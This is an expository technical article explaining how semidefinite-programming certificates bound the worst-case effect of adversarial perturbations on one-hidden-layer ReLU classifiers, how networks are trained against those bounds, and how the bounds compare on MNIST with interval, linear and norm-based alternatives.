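# Training neural networks to be certifiable by semidefinite relaxation bounds

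## Certificates of robustness and training for them

A robustness certificate is a proof that no small change to a given input can alter a neural network's answer. Researchers began to look for such proofs because image classifiers that are accurate on ordinary pictures misclassify adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) derived a certificate from a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem over matrices, and trained a small network to make that certificate strong. Other researchers look for better certificates for networks trained in the ordinary way.

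### Bounding the worst case from two sides

A classifier scores every class and predicts the one with the highest score. The network in the 2018 work has a single hidden layer. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the scores. The usual nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that applies this function is called a neuron. Its input is called the pre-activation and its output the activation.

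The attacker in this setting knows the whole network and can change each coordinate of the input by at most ε. The inputs the attacker can produce form the perturbation ball of radius ε, which is a cube because the ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest coordinate. On MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker shift each pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

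The margin of a wrong class is its score minus the right class's score. The classifier errs when any margin is positive, so the best attack is the point in the ball where the margin is largest.

Attacks give a lower bound on that maximum. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the ball and repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, moving the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. A misclassified point found this way is a real error, but when PGD finds none, a better attack still might. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* that a single team's attacks broke seven defences published at one conference that year.

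A certificate is a proved upper bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is negative for every wrong class, no attack in the ball can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A bound of zero or more is inconclusive because, as Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, an input without a certificate may still be robust.

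Suppose PGD produces errors on 120 of 1,000 test images, while 300 images are either misclassified before any perturbation or lack a certificate. The true worst-case error then lies between 12% and 30%. The 30% is the certified error, and the remaining 70% is the verified accuracy. These two numbers alone are not enough to determine whether the gap comes from a weak attack or a loose bound.

### Why nobody simply computes the maximum

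For a fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can find the largest margin. Some neurons keep the same sign over the whole ball, so they are always on or always off. Each of the others can be on or off, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ patterns.

No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in general. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that exact verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, so a polynomial-time algorithm for all such networks would imply that P = NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, even when the verification question allows a fixed tolerance. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify even a constant fraction of the true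 robust radius.

Practical tools do better than these worst-case results suggest. Branch-and-bound verifiers split undecided neurons into their on and off cases, compute a quick bound for each case, and split again only where the bound is inconclusive. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 international competition for such tools, combines this search with linear bounds. Even so, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe verification as an open problem.

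The easily computed bound in each case comes from a convex relaxation. This replaces the set of input and activation combinations that the network can produce with a larger convex set, and maximises the margin over that. The larger set contains every real combination, so its maximum is at least as large as the true one. Convexity ensures that any local maximum is also global, so a solver can find it reliably. The bound may be loose, because the maximum may occur at a combination that no input produces.

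### One ReLU and its enclosures

If a neuron's pre-activation s lies between −1 and 2, the graph of its ReLU output against s is flat from −1 to 0, then rises in a straight line to (2, 2). Such limits on s are easy to compute in the first layer, where s differs from its value at the clean input by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights.

The interval enclosure uses only the lowest and highest outputs, 0 and 2, so it is a rectangle around the bent line. The linear enclosure is the triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). It is defined by z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), where z is the output and l = −1 and u = 2 are the limits on s. The triangle has an area of 1, compared with 6 for the rectangle.

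| Pre-activation s | True output | Interval enclosure | Linear enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 |

The rectangle discards the relation between a ReLU's input and output, but it requires almost no computation because the limits from one layer feed straight into the next. Interval bounds can therefore be computed at every training step. The triangle is the tightest convex shape around one ReLU, so no method that encloses neurons one at a time can be tighter, given the same limits on s.

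### What a semidefinite program adds

Enclosing neurons one at a time discards the information that they share inputs. In a small example from the second 2018 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues, two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −ε and ε, two neurons compute z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the task is to maximise z₁ + z₂. The true maximum is 2ε. Interval bounds give 4ε, because each pre-activation can separately reach 2ε. Triangle relaxations give 3ε, because at x₁ = ε and x₂ = 0 both real activations equal ε, but each triangle allows 1.5ε regardless of the other neuron's activation.

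A semidefinite program maximises a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the condition that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Here each row and column stands for the number 1, an input or an activation, and each entry stands for the product of its row and column quantities. Constraints on these products can describe a ReLU, z = max(0, s), exactly. The equation z(z − s) = 0 forces z to be either 0 or s, and the conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s make it the larger of the two.

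A symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of dot products between vectors. If the vectors all had to lie along one line, they would behave like ordinary numbers, and the problem would be exact and as hard as before. The semidefinite program relaxes the problem by letting the vectors point in any direction.

The limits on that freedom couple the neurons. In the example, the arrows for x₁ and x₂ have length at most ε. By the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then add up to at most 4ε², so one can be long only if the other is short. The length of a neuron's pre-activation arrow controls how far its activation can exceed the real value, so the more one neuron's activation exceeds its real value, the less the other's can. The resulting bound is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε, compared with 3ε for the triangles.

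With only one neuron, there are no interactions between neurons to capture, and the semidefinite constraints can be slightly looser than the triangle. In the table's example, at s = 0, they allow an output of 0.71 where the triangle allows 0.67. Maleki and colleagues accordingly say that the semidefinite bound is at least as tight as the linear one if it also includes the linear constraints. Writing in late 2026, they also describe it as requiring significantly more computation.

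A solver can stop early and still give a valid upper bound if it works on the dual problem. Stopping the original maximisation early gives a value below the true optimum, which certifies nothing. Every such maximisation has a dual, which is the problem of finding the best proof of an upper bound. For the triangles, the proof is a weighted sum of inequalities. Adding z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 to z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2 gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2ε, and since x₁ ≤ ε, the sum is at most 3ε. The weights, here 1 for each inequality, are a dual solution. Worse weights might give only 4ε, which is looser but still correct.

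For a semidefinite program, the dual weights must also satisfy an eigenvalue condition. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) shows how to correct any violation with a shift the size of the eigenvalue that causes it. Every choice of non-negative weights then yields a valid bound, and the solver can stop as soon as the bound is good enough. The same property makes training practical. In their first paper, Raghunathan and colleagues adjust the dual weights along with the network's weights, and the current values give a certificate at every step.

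### Train for the bound, or find a bound for the network

A valid bound is useless if it exceeds zero on nearly every test image, because the certified error is then close to 100% however robust the network is.

Certified training makes a network easier to certify by minimising the certificate's upper bound on the worst-case loss along with the ordinary loss. Raghunathan and colleagues compare this with software. Most properties of arbitrary programs are undecidable, yet programmers can write programs they can verify, and perhaps a network can learn to be verifiable in the same way. They also argue that the direction of the bound's error matters. Adversarial training, which trains on the perturbed inputs that an attack finds, minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound underestimates the loss where the attack is weak, so the optimiser drifts towards those regions. An upper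 bound overestimates the loss where it is loose, which steers training away from those regions.

According to the survey by Li and colleagues, whose leaderboard runs to August 2022, the best complete verifiers of that time could handle networks of about 100,000 neurons if they were trained to favour certification, and about 10,000 if they were not. But a network trained for one kind of certificate often does badly under another, because each kind depends on a different property of the network. Linear bounds, for example, need networks in which few neurons can switch between on and off.

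The opposite strategy is to improve the bound for a verification-agnostic network, one trained without regard to the method that will later certify it. Dathathri and colleagues give three reasons to want this. First, training can use any method that makes a network robust in practice, even if the result is hard to verify. Second, production systems often have highly specific training pipelines that are difficult to modify. Third, the specification is sometimes itself a learned network. For example, there is no formula for "the same face in different light", so researchers use a generative model to produce the variations and check whether the classifier's answer stays the same as the model's latent code changes. The verifier must then bound the generator as well as the classifier, and certified training of the classifier does not make the generator easier to bound.

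That last case seems the hardest to address with certified training. The pipeline argument is weaker because it concerns the difficulty of changing a system, and a developer who needs the guarantee badly enough may change it anyway. The agnostic strategy is weakest on large networks. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between their semidefinite bound and PGD widened as networks grew, and training that doesn't use the bound isn't designed to keep that gap small.

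### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the changes inside one ball. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around it includes a change of 0.1 to every pixel, which has Euclidean length 2.8, but excludes a change of 0.11 to a single pixel. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule for converting between norms and warn that an attacker who works in a different norm can get around the guarantee. Rotating or shifting the image will usually take it outside the ball as well, and a backdoor planted during training is a different kind of attack. Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that many successful attacks use changes that are clearly visible but inconspicuous, for which no good mathematical model existed.

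The 2025 paper's main objection concerns deployment, where inputs have no labels. On a labelled test set, the certificate is for the correct class, but in deployment it shows only that the answer stays constant around the input received. If an attacker has already altered that input, the certified answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that gives the same answer to everything, which is certified on every input but nearly worthless. They add that published certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other safeguards. They accept that partial protection is still protection, but think "security theatre" is the likelier outcome. Their objection applies to what a company may tell its customers. It is much weaker against using certified error to compare training methods, because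 the labels are known there.

A proof may also fail to hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers model it in exact real arithmetic while the computer uses finite precision. Li and colleagues cite work that exploited rounding errors to fool supposedly complete verifiers. The 2026 competition had to fix a single software version and an output tolerance of 0.0001 to decide which counterexamples to accept. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can still depend on how the computer does the arithmetic when an input is extremely close to a decision boundary.

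## How the 2018 semidefinite bound works and how a network is trained on it

The first of Raghunathan and colleagues' two 2018 certificates bounds how steeply the margin can rise. If a wrong class has a margin of −1 at the clean input, and no change within the ball can raise it by 1, no attack in the ball succeeds. This gradient SDP bound covers networks with one hidden layer, often called two-layer networks because they have two weight matrices. The derivation replaces the true increase in the margin with larger and larger quantities until it reaches one that is quick to compute.

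### From a linear classifier to the steepest gradient

For a linear classifier, the largest increase in the margin can be computed exactly, without a relaxation. The margin is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, so moving coordinate k by at most ε changes the margin by at most ε|wₖ|, where wₖ is that coordinate's weight. The largest possible increase is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker achieves it by shifting every coordinate by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative.

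The gradient ∇f(x) of a curved margin f gives the slope at x in each coordinate direction, so very close to x it acts like the weights of a linear classifier. The fast gradient sign method, an early one-step attack, assumes this gradient is constant throughout the ball. The resulting value, f(x) + ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, is only an estimate of the maximum of f over the ball. A network trained to keep this estimate small can become flat at the training points and bend sharply right beside them, a failure known as gradient masking. Raghunathan and colleagues list distillation and early adversarial training among the defences that showed it.

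They use an exact identity instead. Along the straight line from x to a perturbed input x′, the slopes add up to the total change:

f(x′) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + r(x′ − x)) · (x′ − x) dr

Every point on that line lies in the ball, and at each point the integrand is at most ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient there. So f(x′) is at most f(x) plus ε times the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ in the ball. Making the gradient small at x does not make this bound small if the gradient is large near the edge of the ball.

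### Letting every neuron switch freely

For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is a sum over neurons, f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x). The vector wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight to the wrong class minus its outgoing weight to the right class. By the chain rule, the gradient is Σⱼ vⱼsⱼwⱼ, where sⱼ now denotes the slope of the activation function rather than the pre-activation. The slope is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. The input affects the gradient only through these slopes.

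Finding which combinations of slopes occur inside the ball requires the exponential search that certificates are meant to avoid. Raghunathan and colleagues instead allow every combination with each sⱼ between 0 and 1, whether or not any input produces it.

The ℓ₁ norm of a vector g is the largest value of t·g when each entry of t lies between −1 and 1. With W as the matrix of incoming weights, the bound on the gradient becomes

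max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, over s in [0,1]ᵐ and t in [−1,1]ᵈ,

where m is the number of neurons and d the number of input coordinates. This is a quadratic program, since it multiplies variables in pairs. It describes an attacker who chooses a shift for every pixel and also decides, independently of the pixels, which neurons pass the signal on. For a fixed s the expression is linear in t, and the reverse also holds, so the maximum sits at a corner where every neuron is fully on or off and every pixel moves by the full ε. With sigmoid activations, whose slope never exceeds ¼, the bound shrinks by a factor of four.

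The bound holds even though a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Between any two pre-activations a and b, a ReLU's output changes by s(b − a), where the average slope s is between 0 and 1. Substituting these slopes into the formula for f(x′) − f(x) gives the same quadratic program without calculus. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) mentions this route as an alternative to generalised derivatives.

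As an example, take the two neurons from the earlier comparison of relaxations and subtract 1, so that f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1. At the origin the margin is −1. Moving x₁ to ε raises it by 2ε, the largest increase possible within the ball. In the quadratic program the gradient is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). The absolute values of its entries sum to 2 max(s₁, s₂), which is at most 2. The program therefore also gives 2ε, so the bound is still exact at this stage.

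### Replacing signs with arrows

The quadratic program is still hard. Wang and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues noticed that the program closely resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the greatest total weight. Goemans and Williamson published a semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995, and the 2018 bound relaxes the quadratic program in the same way.

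First, all variables need the same range. Replacing each sⱼ with (1 + sⱼ)/2 lets the new sⱼ run from −1 to 1, as the entries of t already do. With A = Wᵀdiag(v), the objective becomes ½(tᵀA**1** + tᵀAs), where **1** is a vector of ones. The first term is linear in t. To write it as products of two entries, like the second term, the method stacks the constant 1, t and s into one vector y = (1, t, s). The objective is then ¼yᵀMy, where the symmetric matrix M has the entries of A**1** where the constant meets t, the entries of A where t meets s, and zeros elsewhere.

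In the 2018 paper, the printed matrix M has the linear term in the entries where the constant multiplies s. The term belongs where the constant multiplies t, as in Wang and colleagues' restatement. This looks like a slip, because the formula just before the matrix is right, but anyone who copies the printed matrix can get a false certificate. For the single neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the margin can rise by 2ε from the origin, but the printed matrix gives a bound of only ε.

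For the example, M is:

| | 1 | t₁ | t₂ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **t₁** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **t₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **s₁** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **s₂** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The products of the entries of y form a matrix P = yyᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. The relaxation keeps these two properties and forgets that P came from a single list of numbers. The margin in the ball is then at most

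f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩,

where ⟨M, P⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. In the picture of arrows used earlier, each entry of y becomes an arrow of length at most 1, and each product becomes a dot product.

In this example, arrows allow a larger objective than signs do. Apart from the constant, the objective contains t₁s₁ + t₁s₂ + t₂s₁ − t₂s₂. If all four variables are signs, these four terms multiply to −1, so at least one of them is −1 and the sum cannot exceed 2. Now let the constant and t₁ point east, t₂ north, s₁ north-east and s₂ south-east. Each of the four terms equals 1/√2, and the sum is 2√2. With the constant's contribution included, ⟨M, P⟩ is 4 + 4√2, and the increase is (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

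Because M does not depend on the input x, one semidefinite program per pair of classes works for every test image, and certifying a new image takes only an ordinary run of the network. The permitted increase is also proportional to ε, so the same solution gives the largest radius that the bound can certify for each image. In the example, the certified radius at the origin is 1/2.41, or about 0.41, while the true radius is 0.5.

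### The dual, and a proof by hand

Solving the program even once per class pair is slow. For MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons, M has 1 + 784 + 500 = 1,285 rows. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about ten minutes per program with a standard solver, or around eight hours for all 45 pairs of digits. Training would have to repeat this at every step.

The dual avoids the problem. Pick a non-negative number cᵢ for each row of M and split the objective:

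⟨M, P⟩ = ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ + Σᵢ cᵢPᵢᵢ

The last sum is at most Σᵢ cᵢ, since no diagonal entry of P exceeds 1. For a matrix P without negative eigenvalues, the other term is at most the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c) times the sum of P's diagonal. That diagonal sum is at most D, the number of rows. Writing λmax⁺ for the largest eigenvalue, or zero if every eigenvalue is negative, gives

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D·λmax⁺(M − diag(c)) + **1**ᵀmax(c, 0).

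Taking the maximum of c and 0 lets an optimiser vary c freely without invalidating the bound, because a negative entry adds nothing to the sum and can only raise the eigenvalue. The best choice of c makes the right-hand side equal to the optimum of the semidefinite program.

In the example, c = 0 leaves the largest eigenvalue of M itself, √6. Multiplying by 5 rows and by ε/4 gives a bound of 3.06ε, which is valid though loose. A much better choice, in the order constant, t₁, t₂, s₁, s₂, is c = (2, 2 + √2, √2, √2, √2). Writing y₀ for the constant's entry, one can check by multiplying out that

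Σᵢ cᵢyᵢ² − yᵀMy = 2(y₀ − t₁)² + √2(s₁ − (t₁ + t₂)/√2)² + √2(s₂ − (t₁ − t₂)/√2)².

A sum of squares is never negative, so M − diag(c) has no positive eigenvalue and the eigenvalue term is zero. That leaves the sum of the entries of c, which is 4 + 4√2, and a quarter of that is 1 + √2. The arrows above reach the same value, so the semidefinite program gives exactly (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε.

### The training loop

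Ordinary training pushes the right class's score above the others but does nothing to keep the gradient small. Raghunathan and colleagues add a penalty for each pair of classes i and j:

Σₙ loss(xₙ, yₙ) + Σ λᵢⱼ · [D·λmax⁺(Mᵢⱼ − diag(cᵢⱼ)) + **1**ᵀmax(cᵢⱼ, 0)]

The first sum runs over the training examples, where yₙ is the label of image xₙ, and λᵢⱼ sets the strength of each penalty. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero once the right class's score leads the others by a fixed amount. Raising the scores further doesn't reduce the loss, and the penalty favors networks that reach that lead with small gradients.

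Training uses the dual of the semidefinite program, which is a minimisation over the vectors cᵢⱼ, so Adam can adjust these vectors along with the network's weights. The original program is a maximisation over P, and training on it directly would require finding that maximum at each step.

Finding the largest eigenvalue takes the most computation in each step, and its derivative depends only on the corresponding eigenvector u, scaled to length 1. The derivative of the bracketed term with respect to a positive entry cᵢ is 1 − D·uᵢ². The squares uᵢ² average 1/D, so gradient descent raises cᵢ where uᵢ² is above average and lowers it where uᵢ² is below average. The Lanczos algorithm finds u by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors, without a full decomposition. It sometimes fails to converge when the two largest eigenvalues are too close together, and the 2018 code then computes a full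 singular value decomposition instead.

Ten digits form 45 pairs, so updating every pair would still require 45 eigenvectors per step. The code instead picks one digit at random and updates only its nine pairs with the others. The computation needed for the penalty doesn't depend on the batch size, because the penalty doesn't use the images.

Training first used the same strength, 0.05, for every pair. But some pairs were the worst case in the certificate far more often than others, so a weighted version multiplied each pair's strength by the fraction of training images on which one of its two classes was the worst case. It recomputed these fractions every 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The weighted version had both a better certificate and a lower error under PGD.

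The certificate at each step also covers the 36 pairs that the step did not update. Their c may be slightly outdated, which makes their bound looser but still valid. In the 2018 experiments, these running certificates came very close to those from solving each semidefinite program fully. The guarantee depends on the true largest eigenvalue, but Lanczos approaches that value from below, so a final certificate needs a more careful calculation than a training step does.

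The penalty also doesn't include the radius ε. It is used only to compute a certificate, and one trained network has a certificate for every radius. The strength of the penalty determines which radius the network is best suited to. The authors tuned this strength, along with their other settings, on the PGD error at ε = 0.1.

The paper's argument for minimising an upper bound applies here. A looser bound means a larger penalty, which pushes the weights towards networks on which the bound is tight, but the penalty also falls on robust networks that are hard to bound. Wang and colleagues likewise note that training with a loose estimate of the Lipschitz constant strongly restricts the network and can significantly hurt its accuracy.

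### Cheaper norms, and bounds that use the input

Raghunathan and colleagues compare their bound with two simpler ones. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can lengthen a vector. A corner of the ball lies at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre, W stretches this distance by at most ‖W‖₂, and the ReLUs never increase it. The outgoing weights then turn it into a change in the margin of at most

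ε√d · ‖W‖₂ · ‖v‖₂.

The Frobenius bound replaces the spectral norm ‖W‖₂ with the square root of the sum of all squared weights. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it is easier to penalise, and common weight decay already penalises it.

Both bounds are loose partly because they enclose a cube in a sphere, which introduces a factor of √d, or 28 for an MNIST image. They are also computed as if the direction W stretches most were the one to which the outgoing weights respond most. The gradient SDP bound is never looser than the spectral one, because the arrows for t have a combined squared length of at most d, just like the numbers they replace, and the inequalities behind the spectral bound also hold for arrows.

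The linear and interval bounds instead start from the range of each pre-activation around the particular input. The table compares all the bounds on the example. The last two columns hold for radii up to 0.5, where neither neuron can switch on or off.

| Bound | Increase from (0, 0) | Certified radius at (0, 0) | Increase from (1, 0) | Increase from (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2ε | 0.50 | 2ε | 0 |
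| Quadratic program | 2ε | 0.50 | 2ε | 2ε |
| Gradient SDP | 2.41ε | 0.41 | 2.41ε | 2.41ε |
| Spectral | 2.83ε | 0.35 | 2.83ε | 2.83ε |
| Linear | 3ε | 0.33 | 2ε | 0 |
| Frobenius | 4ε | 0.25 | 4ε | 4ε |
| Interval | 4ε | 0.25 | 4ε | 0 |

At the origin both neurons can switch, and the gradient SDP bound beats the linear one because it takes into account that they share inputs. At (1, 0) both neurons stay on throughout the ball. The network is linear there, the triangle around each ReLU shrinks to a line, and the linear bound is exact. The gradient SDP bound stays at 2.41ε because it ignores the input. (The margin at (1, 0) is already +1, so there is nothing to certify, but the increases are still comparable.)

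At (−1, 0) with ε = 0.45, the linear bound certifies the input and the gradient SDP bound does not. Both neurons are off and the margin is −1, and no perturbation in the ball changes it. The gradient SDP bound nevertheless allows the margin to reach −1 + 1.09 = 0.09, which is above zero. Raghunathan and colleagues say that neither bound is always tighter than the other, and a network with two neurons is enough to show this.

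### Where the slack comes from

Grothendieck's inequality limits how much the maximum can grow when signs are replaced by unit vectors. The largest value of Σ Aₖⱼtₖsⱼ over unit vectors tₖ and sⱼ, with dot products in place of ordinary products, is at most K_G times its largest value over signs (±1). K_G is a universal constant that doesn't depend on the matrix A or its size.

Wang and colleagues show that the inequality covers the 2018 bound. Every product in the objective pairs a t with either an s or the constant, so the t's form one side and the s's and the constant form the other. The constant can be treated as another free sign because flipping all the signs at once leaves every product unchanged. In 2022 they stated that K_G was below 1.783. Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, have since proved that it lies between 1.773 and 1.7799.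 The increase given by the semidefinite program is therefore at most 1.78 times the increase that the quadratic program allows. In the example the ratio is 1.21.

Such a constant exists because arrows can be turned back into signs without losing too much value. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes every upper bound on K_G as essentially an algorithm for doing this. The simplest one cuts space with a random plane through the origin and labels each arrow +1 or −1 according to its side. If two unit arrows have dot product p, their labels have an average product of (2/π)·arcsin p, which is roughly but not exactly proportional to p. In 1977 Krivine removed this distortion by first replacing the arrows with others whose dot products cancel the arcsine. The labels then keep 56% of the arrows' value on average. Some choice of signs must do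 at least as well as the average, so the arrows' value can exceed that of the best signs by a factor of at most 1/0.56, or about 1.78.

The better-known guarantee for MAXCUT, that the true optimum is at least 0.878 times the relaxed one, doesn't apply to M because it holds only for matrices built from graphs in a particular way.

Some failures to certify an image are therefore not caused by this step. Suppose an image has a margin of −1 and the semidefinite program's bound on the increase is more than 1.78. The quadratic program's bound must then be more than 1, so even solving it exactly would not certify the image.

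No efficient algorithm can promise a better factor for all networks either. Wang and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Raghavendra and Steurer that beating K_G on the sign problem is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on semidefinite relaxation is NP-hard. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that it comes with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The hardness carries over to networks because giving every neuron a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite outgoing weight turns the quadratic program into the sign problem.

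The error from allowing every activation pattern has no comparable limit. Two such twins cancel exactly, so a network made of one pair has a constant margin and a true increase of zero. The quadratic program allows one twin to be on while the other is off, which no input can cause, so it gives a positive increase, and the ratio of that increase to the true one is infinite. Biases, the constants that many networks add to each pre-activation, also help determine which patterns can occur, but Wang and colleagues point out that this kind of bound ignores them. They cite a proof by Jordan and Dimakis that, for ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, approximating the true Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method removes this slack in every case.

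Training can remove some of it. A pair of nearly cancelling neurons adds little to the margin but a lot to the penalty, so the penalty pushes the optimiser to shrink them, which an ordinary loss function does not do.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest how large each loss is on ordinary networks. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST without any penalty and bounded the gradient of a single class score. With 16 hidden neurons, they could also solve the quadratic program exactly by trying every on-off pattern. The exact value was 175.2, and the semidefinite value was 185.2, or 6% higher. The steepest gradient among 200,000 sampled inputs was also 175.2, so allowing impossible patterns did not raise the maximum on this network. With 256 neurons, there were too many patterns to try. The semidefinite value was 425, at most 38% above the true maximum, since one sampled input had a gradient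 of 307. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gave a bound of 2,697.

The bound does well in these figures, which concern the steepest gradient anywhere in input space. But a certificate applies the same bound to every image, however flat the network is around it, and assumes that the gradient stays that steep all the way from the image to the edge of the ball. If certificates for such networks turn out to be useless, this is the more likely cause, and a better solution of the semidefinite program would not help.

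### Why the derivation stops at one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each term of the objective multiplies one t by one s, and the matrix P has an entry for every such pair. A second hidden layer adds its own slopes s′, so the gradient contains products t·s·s′, for which P has no entry, and each further layer adds another factor.

Maximising such a polynomial over a cube is much harder. Wang and colleagues note that problems of this type can encode finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a constant factor unless P = NP. So nothing like Grothendieck's inequality holds for polynomials over a cube in general. Some methods introduce new variables for the higher products, but the resulting problems grow quickly. Wang and colleagues projected that one such method, LiPopt, would take at least 200 hours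 to compute a single bound using products of three variables, on a network with only eight hidden neurons.

To handle deeper networks, a certificate can treat each neuron's output as a separate variable instead of multiplying out the gradient. Quadratic constraints then need to link only one layer to the next, so pairs of variables are enough at any depth. Raghunathan and colleagues built their second 2018 certificate, the activation SDP bound, this way. It also takes the individual input into account, which requires solving a new semidefinite program for each input.

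## The first test on MNIST, beside a network trained on a linear-programming bound

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the gradient SDP bound on the 10,000 MNIST test digits with a radius of 0.1. They varied the training objective across five networks, each with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Wider networks were not much more accurate. At about the same time, Wong and Kolter (2017) trained networks on a bound from linear programming in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Wong and Kolter also supplied a network with 500 hidden neurons, so Raghunathan and colleagues could try each certificate on the other team's network.

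### Five ways to train one architecture

The ordinary network was trained on the cross-entropy loss alone, which is large when the right class gets a low probability. Two networks were trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, one using the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix and the other its spectral norm. The adversarially trained network's loss was the loss on clean digits plus half the loss on digits perturbed by PGD within a radius of 0.3, three times the radius used in the test. The fifth network was trained on the hinge loss plus the SDP penalty.

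The SDP-trained network misclassified 4.2% of the clean digits. PGD raised its error to 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures), and the certificate proves that no attack in the ball can raise it above 35%. The network was also robust to two other attacks, though its training used none of the three.

The adversarially trained network did better under attack, with a PGD error of 11%, but its certificate was of little use. The gradient SDP bound was much tighter on this network than the Frobenius and spectral bounds, but was still far above the PGD error.

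Both networks with norm penalties had PGD errors above 35%, which is more than any attack can cause on the SDP-trained network. The norm penalties shrink the two layers of weights separately, whereas the SDP penalty depends on how the layers together affect the margin. On the Frobenius network, the SDP bound was fairly close to the PGD error, but only because both were high, so the tight bound did not mean that the network was robust.

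The SDP-trained network came with a certificate from its dual weights. To get one for the other four networks, the team had to solve all 45 programs after training, which took eight hours per network, or about three seconds per test digit. The team had tuned its settings on the PGD error, so a certified error below 35% may have been possible.

### A straight line for each neuron

Wong and Kolter start from the triangle that encloses each ReLU. A linear program over these triangles gives a valid bound, but solving one for every image and every wrong class would be far too slow for training. They instead compute a slightly looser bound using passes through the network, without a solver.

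The method replaces each ReLU with a straight line whose slope dⱼ depends on the image. The slope is 0 if neuron j stays off throughout the ball and 1 if it stays on. If the neuron can switch, its pre-activation runs from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, and the slope is u/(u − l), the same as the triangle's top edge.

When a switching neuron has a positive outgoing weight, a high activation helps the attacker, so the line must lie above the ReLU, and the method uses the top edge. When the outgoing weight is negative, the line must lie below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 satisfies this, and Wong and Kolter reuse the slope dⱼ. A different slope might be better, but every slope in this range gives a valid bound, and dⱼ keeps the computation linear.

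With straight lines in place of ReLUs, the network is a linear classifier, for which the worst case has a formula. For one hidden layer without biases, the margin anywhere in the ball is at most

Σⱼ vⱼdⱼ(wⱼ·x) + ε‖Σⱼ vⱼdⱼwⱼ‖₁ + Σ dⱼ|lⱼ|·max(vⱼ, 0),

where the last sum runs over the neurons that can switch.

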